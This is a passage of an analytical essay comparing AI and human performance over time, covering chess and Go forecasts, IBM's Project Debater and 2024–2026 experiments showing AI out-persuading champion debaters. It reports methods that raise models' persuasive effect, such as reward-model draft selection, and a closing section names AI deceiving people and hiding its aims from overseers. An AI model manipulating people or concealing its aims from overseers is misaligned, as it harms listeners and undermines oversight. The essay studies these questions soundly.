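| Jim Adams, Association for Computing Machinery | 1990 | 1994 | 3 early | 12 early |
| Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 late | 4–14 late |

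Most of these predictions come from *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion that reports Levy's work and the survey of 43 people. Berliner's comes from a newspaper column, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, and Adams's from *Deep Thought* (Compute!, 1990). Simon and Newell's comes from *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Crocker, 1997). Crocker doubted that even the 1997 match had fulfilled their prediction, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds of a real championship.

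The median forecast of 2000 was good for the first win but six years too early for lasting superiority. The mean forecast of 2005 was almost exactly right for lasting superiority. Some people in the 1993 discussion saw that the question was ambiguous and gave separate dates for a single game and a match. One guessed 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match, which was 23 years too late. Another thought that a champion would never agree to a match after losing a game to an improving machine.

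*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a panel of specialists, also distinguished between kinds of contest. Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a twelve-game match within 25. Schaeffer, on the same panel, thought that conventional methods would be inadequate for "a long time to come". He had just seen Tinsley, playing checkers against the program Chinook, spot a winning plan 34 half-moves before Chinook detected that it was in trouble, and he doubted that deeper search alone could close that gap. Deep Blue beat the chess champion six years later with a largely conventional approach.

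Simple extrapolation did better than most individual judgement. Levy's line through the ratings of 1967 to 1985 missed the first win by only three years. Levy evidently did not trust it, since he answered 2014 in the 1989 survey. A program's author or admirer tended to predict too early a date, as Berliner did. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recalled that Kasparov, the champion, was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Larsen later that year.

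Extrapolation also worked fairly well in Go. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play by about 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Progress then slowed, and the same extrapolation made about a year before AlphaGo's victory would probably have given a later date, but progress sped up again in the last weeks before the match. After AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public, an expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". That near-parity result was a better guide than the slower trend of the preceding years because it showed that a new method had changed the rate of progress.

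Recent forecasts of AI progress in general have mostly been too slow. Experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, but models reached that standard in 2025. The broadest review of such forecasts is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which looked back in October 2026 over 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

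Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. They had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

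Todd attributes part of his error to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks tiny, but it is a doubling. Extending it in a straight line gives 6 per cent next, while continued doubling gives 8, then 16, then 32. AI progress had also sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether the faster rate would last, often guessed halfway between it and the old one, but the faster rate continued. Other forecasters may have made the same mistake. If so, the misses are closer to one large mistake about the rate of progress than to a dozen separate ones, and the same people could be too optimistic next time if progress slows.

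Todd also found exceptions. His own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, although superforecasters' figure of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was too low by July. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

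## IBM's debating machine: a near-parity result in persuasion that led nowhere directly

In June 2018, IBM staged the first live public debates between people and a machine, Project Debater. Forecasters had no record of machine persuasion comparable to the decades of ratings they could extrapolate from in chess. Project Debater split two debates with Israeli champions and lost a third to a more celebrated opponent eight months later. IBM then stopped trying to make it a better debater. AI later overtook skilled human persuaders in experiments, but with a different kind of program.

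### How the machine built a speech

Noam Slonim, a researcher at IBM's Haifa laboratory, proposed the project in 2011, shortly after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting system as four modules working together.

The argument-mining module searched about 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM had already split into sentences and indexed. For each *motion* (the statement under debate), it retrieved sentences likely to contain relevant claims or evidence, ranked them with neural networks and estimated which side each supported. Another module held general arguments that people had written or edited for use on many topics. For instance, the warning that a ban may create a black market can be used in a debate on alcohol or the organ trade.

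For rebuttals, the system listed points the opponent might make, transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which points came up and chose a reply to each. A final module removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template to produce a speech, which a synthetic voice read aloud.

A mistake at any step could spoil the speech. If the system misjudged which side a sentence supported, it argued for its opponent. The errors shown in the slides of *Project Debater* (Slonim, 2019) include a speech that offered global cooling as "a welcome alternative to global warming".

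Across 78 test motions, mined sentences supplied about 42 per cent of the words and rebuttals about 14 per cent. The remaining 45 per cent or so came from the library of general arguments and stock phrases, so people had prepared nearly half of the text in advance. A Go program can improve by playing itself, but much of Project Debater could improve only if people wrote more material or labelled more examples.

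### One debate each in 2018

In every public debate, each side gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute second speech and a two-minute summary. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support won. Project Debater always argued for the motion.

| Date | Opponent | Motion | Audience | Net change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Noa Ovadia | Subsidise space exploration | A few dozen | 2 people towards Ovadia |
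| June 2018 | Dan Zafrir | Increase the use of telemedicine | A few dozen | 9 people towards the machine |
| February 2019 | Harish Natarajan | Subsidise preschool | About 800 | 17 percentage points towards Natarajan |

The 2018 figures come from Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition*. Other outlets reported different results. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely* reported that the humans won, while The Irish Times scored it "man 1, machine 1".

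The tie is the most defensible of the three verdicts, but the votes were weak evidence. Suppose ten people changed their minds in the space debate, each as likely to move one way as the other. A net shift of two or more in either direction would then happen about three times in four. The nine-person shift on telemedicine is harder to explain by chance, but The Irish Times noted that many IBM employees were in the room and may have been rooting for the machine. IBM also didn't have two people debate telemedicine before a similar audience, so nobody knows how many listeners would have come to support it regardless of who argued for it.

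IBM also chose the topics. BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans* reports that the company had a list of around 100 topics it expected to produce a meaningful debate, given the articles in the system's memory. The system had not trained on these topics, but its method suited those with plenty of newspaper coverage. Ovadia, however, had practised against the machine for several months, which gave her a chance to learn how it argued.

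### The 2019 vote

Natarajan was a stronger opponent. He had won the European championship in 2012, reached the final of the world championship in 2016 and held the record for most competition victories. He and the machine had never debated each other, and both learned the motion 15 minutes before they began. Project Debater called preschool subsidies a moral duty and cited research on their benefits. Natarajan replied that the money would do more good elsewhere and that such subsidies tend to become a giveaway to the middle class.

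Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 13 per cent opposed it. Afterwards, 62 per cent supported it and 30 per cent opposed it, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). This was a net shift of 17 points from the machine's side to Natarajan's.

The scoring made the machine's task much harder. It could gain at most the 21 per cent who did not already agree with it, while Natarajan could gain up to 87 per cent. Even if everyone in the hall had ended up on the machine's side, it would have gained only four points more than Natarajan did.

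That ceiling can't by itself explain why the machine lost supporters. But a side that starts with most of the audience also has more people to lose. Suppose the two debaters were equally persuasive, in the sense that each converted the same fraction *r* of the other's original supporters, and the undecided stayed put. The net movement towards Natarajan would be

79*r* − 13*r* = 66*r*

Setting this equal to 17 gives *r* = 0.26. Natarajan would have won over about 20 per cent of the audience and lost about 3 per cent, for a net gain of 17 points. We would therefore expect this result from two equally good debaters who each converted about a quarter of the other's supporters.

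The result also fits a one-sided defeat. If the machine converted nobody, Natarajan needed to convert only 17 of the machine's 79 points of support, or 22 per cent. The overall percentages don't show which happened, because they leave out how many people moved in each direction. If the two were equally skilled, nearly a quarter of the audience must have switched sides in 25 minutes. That seems like a lot, so Natarajan was probably more persuasive, though we don't know by how much.

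All 800 people heard the same debate, so a larger audience would not have helped much. If they all voted, the margin of error on the 17-point shift was only about three points. To separate the skill of the debaters from the appeal of their sides, IBM would have needed many motions, and debates in which Natarajan argued for the subsidy and the machine argued against it.

The audience also voted on which side had better enriched their knowledge. Almost 60 per cent chose the machine, against 20 per cent for Natarajan (Synced, 2019). In 2018, too, listeners had favoured the machine on this question but preferred the humans' delivery. People can evidently learn more from one speaker and still find the other more convincing. The enrichment vote is evidence that the machine was good at finding facts, which is part of persuasion, but it doesn't change the result of the vote on persuasion itself.

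### "It came close"

Much of the press described the 2019 debate as a narrow defeat. Carville and Kahn (2019) wrote in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* that IBM had fallen short but "it came close." VentureBeat (2019) reported an apparent draw, because 17 per cent had changed their minds on each side. That counted the same shift twice, once as people left the machine's side and again as they joined Natarajan's.

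Judged by the votes alone, a 17-point swing wasn't close. Reporters were probably impressed that a computer could argue about public policy for 25 minutes and mostly make sense, which few people had expected. That was a real achievement, but it showed how much computers had improved, not how close they were to matching a champion debater.

Comparisons with Deep Blue encouraged the idea that Project Debater would go on to win. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, which announced the 2018 debates, grouped Project Debater with Deep Blue and Watson. Slonim's slides also list the three together and credit Project Debater as the first computer to "successfully debate champion debaters", which it could do without winning. Newcomb (2018), in *Resolved*, thought AI was "catching up so fast" with the human brain, but the 2018 debates were the first public measurement, so they could not show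 how quickly AI was improving. Before the debate, Natarajan watched a documentary about AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and noticed how overconfident the human side had been.

Ranit Aharonov, who managed IBM's project, told iTnews in *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019) that beating people at debating was "not really an interesting goal". The purpose was to develop tools that find and organise information for people making decisions. Having just lost, IBM had a reason to play down the contest, but its later choices suggest that Aharonov meant it.

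Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee who attended the 2018 debates, gave the most sceptical account. In The Conversation, he praised the engineering but noted that the speeches drifted between topics and the rebuttal became repetitive. The system could not adapt its language to its audience or use the rhetorical techniques that win people over. Reed concluded that AI was "most certainly not on the verge" of out-debating people, and was as far from it as Roman experiments with steam were from the industrial revolution.

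### Seventy-eight motions instead of one

Slonim and colleagues agreed that an audience vote was a poor test, and their 2021 paper in *Nature* reports a much better one. They collected opening speeches on 78 motions from Project Debater, several other automatic systems and human experts. Fifteen experienced online raters read each speech without knowing its source and scored, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the motion.

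Project Debater scored well above every other automatic system and fairly close to the human experts, but the experts' lead was statistically significant. The raters read the speeches as text, so that lead did not come from the machine's synthetic voice or the humans' better delivery.

In the test of a longer exchange, no human expert took the machine's place for comparison. Twenty raters read an opening speech by Project Debater, a human speech against the motion and the machine's reply, then judged whether the machine had given a "decent performance". Its average score was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions and above the neutral 3 on all but three. Without a comparison, these scores can't show how far behind human experts it was once rebuttals began. Slonim told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system remained "somewhat inferior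 on average" to expert debaters.

Its quality also varied a lot by topic. In a separate set of 36 motions, the system produced an average of 1,496 words on the motions where it did best and 793 on those where it did worst, mainly because it found fewer usable arguments in its articles for the latter. On a motion about artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. According to Slonim's slides, IBM picked the preschool motion from its test set partly for its chances of producing a meaningful debate. The public therefore probably saw the machine on one of its better topics, and the wider evaluation is a fairer guide to its strength.

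### A crossover by another route

IBM had tested the system periodically during its development and found clear improvement. Someone who saw those results in 2019 could reasonably have expected it to catch up with the experts soon, assuming IBM kept working on it as a debater.

By November 2019 IBM was using the technology to assist human debaters. At the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, it condensed more than 1,100 arguments submitted by the public into a short case for each side, and two teams of people then continued the debate. IBM put some of the language technology into its Watson business products in 2020 (Fortune, 2020). It used another part to summarise more than 550,000 comments from an employee survey. About three years after the San Francisco debate, Slonim told Wodecki of the trade publication AI Business that the team was "taking other directions" instead of trying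 to improve the live debate system.

IBM had also retired Deep Blue, but other chess programs were improving by similar methods and eventually surpassed it. Slonim and colleagues knew of no automatic system other than Project Debater that could take part in a full debate, so this line of development ended when IBM moved on.

In their paper, Slonim and colleagues also explain why they expected further progress to be difficult. Debating lacks clearly defined moves and enough recorded examples to train on, as well as an automatic way to decide who won. A debater also has to make sense to the audience, whereas a program can win a game with moves that nobody understands. They thought debating was probably not "readily amenable to a single end-to-end solution", meaning one model that does everything from reading the motion to writing the speech.

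Large language models turned out to be that kind of solution. They learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing, without separate modules for evidence, rebuttal and style. In the 2021 comparison, Project Debater comfortably beat a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that IBM had trained further on debate speeches. This version was one of the weaker systems compared.

Four years later, Slonim and other researchers repeated part of the comparison with GPT-4.1, a much later OpenAI model, in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4.1 a short prompt asking for a 600-word speech, collected 152 speeches on the topics IBM had used, and compared them with 152 by human experts. Five AI models judged the speeches, and all five gave GPT-4.1 the higher average score.

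This is weaker evidence than a vote by people. The AI judges had agreed fairly well with human raters on the older speeches, but no person rated the new ones. AI judges may also favour tidy structure, which GPT-4.1's written speeches had and the experts' speeches, transcribed from recordings, often lacked. A general preference for machine-written text is a less likely explanation, because strong AI judges had scored the GPT-2 speeches far lower than people did. The study covered only opening speeches, so it could not show that GPT-4.1 would win a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026, with human listeners and champion debaters, and AI did better.

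Someone who predicted from the 2018 tie that AI would out-argue experts within a decade was therefore right, but mostly by luck. AI overtook experts seven or eight years after the tie, which is within the range for the games, but almost none of the progress came from improving Project Debater. Reed was right about the machine's limits, but if the comparison with Roman steam power was a forecast for AI in general, it was far too pessimistic.

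Project Debater stitched together newspaper sentences and could not adapt to its listeners, yet it competed closely with national champions, so matching skilled debaters probably didn't require anything like a human understanding of the audience. But the debates gave no indication of which method would succeed, or when. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, came closer by pointing to new language models from Google and OpenAI that could write much longer passages of human-like text than before. In 2019 those models were worse debaters than Project Debater, but they were improving quickly and their developers intended to keep working on them.

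## Controlled experiments on persuasion: from parity to superiority over experts

IBM's debating machine fell short of human experts, but by 2024 researchers were reporting that large language models were about as persuasive as people. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was clearly more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Better models and differences in how researchers ran the contests each explain part of that change.

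The AI company Anthropic published one of the first of these ties in April 2024. Participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading a written argument for it, and the argument's score was the change in their rating. Anthropic compared arguments by people with arguments by three generations of its own Claude models. Each generation scored higher than the last, among both the small and the large models, and the scores of the newest large model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ statistically from the human ones. Axios reported this as equality in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), but a non-significant difference can't establish equality. Still, the upward trend across generations makes this tie a better reason than most to expect AI to pull ahead.

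*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had participants hold short, live debates of several rounds against either another person or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person. With them, it was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Those odds of 1.81 to 1 (0.644/0.356) correspond to a lead of about 103 Elo points. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* misreported the result as GPT-4 being 64.4 per cent more persuasive.

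The tie without personal facts was only approximate, because that comparison had about 300 participants. Suppose half of them faced each kind of opponent and their opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. The margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × 25 × √(2/150), or about 5.7 points. Adjusting for participants' opinions before the debate might reduce it to three or four points. GPT-4 could therefore have had a real lead of three points that went undetected.

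*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) dealt with small samples by pooling seven studies, including this one, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and people in total. The pooled Hedges' *g* was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09, where *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. With a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's lead is half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind to two points ahead.

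That average is fairly precise, but results varied between studies, and an estimated 76 per cent of that variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences rather than chance. AI evidently did better than people in some settings and worse in others, so "about equal" may not describe any particular setting.

### What the average hides

Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five used a live exchange. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, a newsletter on AI research, complained that many persuasion studies really test whether AI can write as well as a person. A single message gives AI no chance to answer a reader's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the two formats. A 200-word message by the OpenAI model GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, while a conversation with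 the same model moved them by 10.5.

A weak format can also produce a tie by making both sides ineffective. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), people read texts on ten divisive issues that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader. These texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no human persuaders, but a person whose texts also had no effect would have tied with GPT-4.

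The pooled average also combines results from old and new models. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were at least three years old when the meta-analysis appeared in December 2025. Tadepalli thinks differences in model, format and topic explain why later studies, which tested the latest models in live conversation, found AI more persuasive than humans.

This is plausible, but the meta-analysis provides little support for it, because the three factors changed together. Every test of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used a one-off message, and every test of a Claude model used a conversation. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its one-off messages were all about health and its conversations all about politics. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model with all three factors, which accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies. However, it estimated six numbers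 from only 12 results, and it implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. The model seems to have been fitted to noise, and they warn that it may have been.

Conversation with a recent model didn't guarantee a win either. For a Claude model discussing politics, the relevant coefficients sum to −0.015 (0.442 − 0.236 − 0.221), which is a tie. That estimate comes from two comparisons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which together had nearly half of all the participants.

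### Champions, canvassers and a £1,000 prize

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data. The first three studies covered ten UK policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Listeners rated a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or one of six AI models, which ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

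The weakest human group was ordinary members of the public. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted for the ten proposals they expected to argue best. Every group except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

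| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
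| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Another eight hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

AI moved listeners by about 13.9 points in the first two studies. The leads in the first four rows are slightly smaller than simple subtraction would give, because they come from a calculation that pools three studies, in which AI's effect is about a point lower.

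The tournament winners and debaters also had a reason to try hard in every conversation. They earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone who moved listeners 60 per cent as far as AI did would get £9.

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. It also showed them what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Two four-hour sessions may have been too short, however, since backgammon experts took years to absorb what they learned from TD-Gammon.

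Group averages could hide a few people who are better than AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points. But even a coached debater held only about 25 conversations, and the method pulls estimates based on so little data towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, whereas chance would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI. The sample therefore shows no sign of anyone more persuasive than AI, though such people may exist and not have been recruited.

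AI was ahead on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially favoured the proposal less. It led by 8.7 points among those a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinion and by 3.7 points among those three-quarters of the way up, which fits a ceiling effect.

The fourth study tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade listeners to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and AI by 17.2 pence.

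Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 10.8 pence is well supported, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anything from about zero to 12.8 pence. Linch thinks the result overstates AI's ability, since people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently from an ordinary donation. The researchers also acknowledge the low stakes. The canvassers were presumably more used to talking than typing.

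In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the listeners again, typically ten months after the first two studies and about five months after the others. The effects of AI and human persuaders had both shrunk substantially, and there was no detectable effect on donations. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 40 per cent of both the AI and human effects remained, AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters would shrink to about 1.6 points.

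### A narrow human range

On this measure, humans range from 4.7 for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached champions, a spread of only five points. AI's lead over the coached champions is nearly as large.

The Elo scale allows a comparison with chess. Suppose that listeners' final answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for their initial opinions. A listener who talked to a coached champion would then move further than one who talked to a random layperson about 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 65 Elo points. The human range in chess is about 2,080 points, some thirty times as wide. The result of a single conversation depends mostly on the listener rather than on the persuader's skill.

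An AI that ties with laypeople therefore needs only a small improvement to beat champions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues directly compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive. That gain, made in less than eight months, equals 70 per cent of the gap between laypeople and coached champions. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion, so a tie with online workers in persuasion is a much more urgent sign than a tie with a club player was in chess.

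One update isn't enough to establish a steady rate of improvement, though. GPT-4.5, which was probably a much larger model, reached 10.5 points, less than the March version of GPT-4o. The range of human persuasive ability may also be wider than these experiments suggest. The professional canvassers did no better than the tournament's best amateurs, so some persuasive skills may not help in text chat. For example, a politician who is brilliant at persuading a crowd in person might not be much better than a layperson when typing.

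### A tie produced by the rules

In the second study, the researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly human message length and reply speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. The restricted version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

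Models don't reliably write to a requested length, so the researchers adjusted their request each day. If *E* is the target average, *p* the share of the planned conversations already completed and *M* the model's average so far, the length to request next is

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through the study, for example, would get a request for (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words.

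AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the researchers had tested only this version, they would have reported parity between AI and some of the world's best debaters. The models had the same knowledge and ability to construct an argument as before, so the match conditions caused the tie.

The unrestricted result is the better guide to text campaigns, where nobody would slow the chatbot down, but the restricted tie may be the better guide to telephone calls. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150, and no listener can take in 294 spoken words in under a second, so speech would remove much of the human handicap. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and they point out that it differs from text in other ways, such as the rapport between speakers.

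The chat program also limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone using AI-written text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. Campaign workers who send text messages can often paste in prepared replies, and the debaters might have narrowed the gap if they could have done the same.

The researchers think AI leads because it supplies more information. Its unrestricted conversations contained about 37 checkable factual claims, and the restricted ones about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something by about 12 points each, but its scores for being enjoyable and making the listener feel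 understood fell by only about half as much.

A rough calculation supports most of this explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6. AI's 37 claims are three doublings above 4.6, so its lead of 4.1 points is about 1.4 points per doubling. At that rate, coaching should have added about 0.9 points, close to the one point observed. But the restricted AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have led by nearly two points, and it had no lead. Perhaps human debaters' claims are each slightly more persuasive, or perhaps long, instant replies impress people in themselves. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

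### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are the best evidence on how developers or users could increase a model's persuasive effect. In these experiments, 76,977 participants in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. There were no human persuaders, but the format was otherwise similar to that of the later experiments.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
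|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the gain between them probably came from post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. That gain was larger than the 3.2 points estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing. Forecasts based only on the size of future models could therefore miss sudden jumps in persuasiveness.

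The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each draft reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts at every turn, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A safety test that covers only the largest commercial models would miss small persuasive models like this one.

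Slonim and colleagues had expected debating systems to improve slowly because, unlike in games, no program could determine who had won. A reward model can do this imperfectly, though the researchers needed more than 56,000 conversations with real people to train it. It added only about 0.6 points to the models that developers had already trained extensively, while self-play in Go produced far larger gains.

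The small gain from personal information is surprising because, in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 went from a tie to a clear win when it had such information. Dalmiere and colleagues converted that win into a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, which would be about eight points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The larger experiments tried several ways of tailoring a conversation, and none added more than one point. The debates had a different format, but they also had so few participants that chance may well have inflated the effect.

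Instructions based on popular theories of persuasion also did badly. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers caution that these methods may still work well when people use them. Listeners might, for instance, find sympathy from a machine less convincing than sympathy from a person.

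The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all conditions. The false claims don't seem to have made it persuasive, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to provide real ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts when they have to produce so many.

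This estimate also gives reason to doubt that AI's persuasiveness is still growing quickly. It came from models available by May 2025, yet it is higher than the 13.9 points that mostly newer models achieved in the 2026 experiments. The later experiments used other topics and no reward model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no clear sign that AI became much more persuasive after spring 2025. Theories of communication predict a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues accept that such a limit could restrict further gains.

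### When AI overtook people

Together, the two sets of experiments give an estimate of when AI overtook humans. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points, well above the 4.7 later measured for random laypeople and about level with the 8.3 for elite debaters before coaching. The March 2025 version reached 11.8, two points above the debaters after coaching. On these figures, AI had overtaken ordinary people in text conversation by August 2024 and champion debaters by about March 2025.

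The estimate is rough because the topics differed and the debaters had chosen theirs. But the GPT-4o figures average over eight kinds of instruction, several of which made the model less persuasive, while all the models in the 2026 experiments on opinions used the most effective kind. The comparison may well understate what GPT-4o could do.

If these dates are about right, the best-known parity finding was out of date when it appeared. Hölbling and colleagues finished searching for studies on 22 May 2025, by which time GPT-4o had probably overtaken the champions. When they published in December, the first study with elite debaters was already under way. Their conclusion fairly summarized the studies they had, but a reader who took it to describe current AI, and so expected superiority to come later, would have been wrong. Running and publishing an experiment can take a year or more, and a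 meta-analysis adds another delay, which in persuasion is long enough for AI to cross most of the human range.

The tie that Anthropic reported in April 2024 was a more useful warning. It came about a year before AI is estimated to have overtaken champion debaters, and about two years before anyone published direct evidence that it had. That interval is short by the standards of the games, similar to those in Go and no-limit poker.

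It is less clear whether this amounts to lasting superiority. AI won repeatedly, on every topic and against every group, but always in text conversations with paid participants in the UK. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would give a conversation such sustained attention outside a survey. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and AI's advantage may not hold against a friend, doctor or local politician whom the participant already trusts.

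## Contests of deception: lying, passing as human and catching liars

The experiments with champion debaters measured how far AI moved people's opinions, whether or not it argued honestly. Deception has to be tested separately, and the word covers four abilities: passing as human, getting people to believe falsehoods, detecting lies, and hiding one's aims from an overseer.

There is good evidence that AI has overtaken ordinary people at passing as human in short text chats. It has probably also overtaken them at spreading falsehoods in conversation and at spotting lies in written statements, but there is less evidence for this, and it comes from narrower tasks. Safety researchers worry most about AI hiding its aims, and nobody can say whether AI has overtaken people at this, because people seldom take the same test.

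### Passing as human

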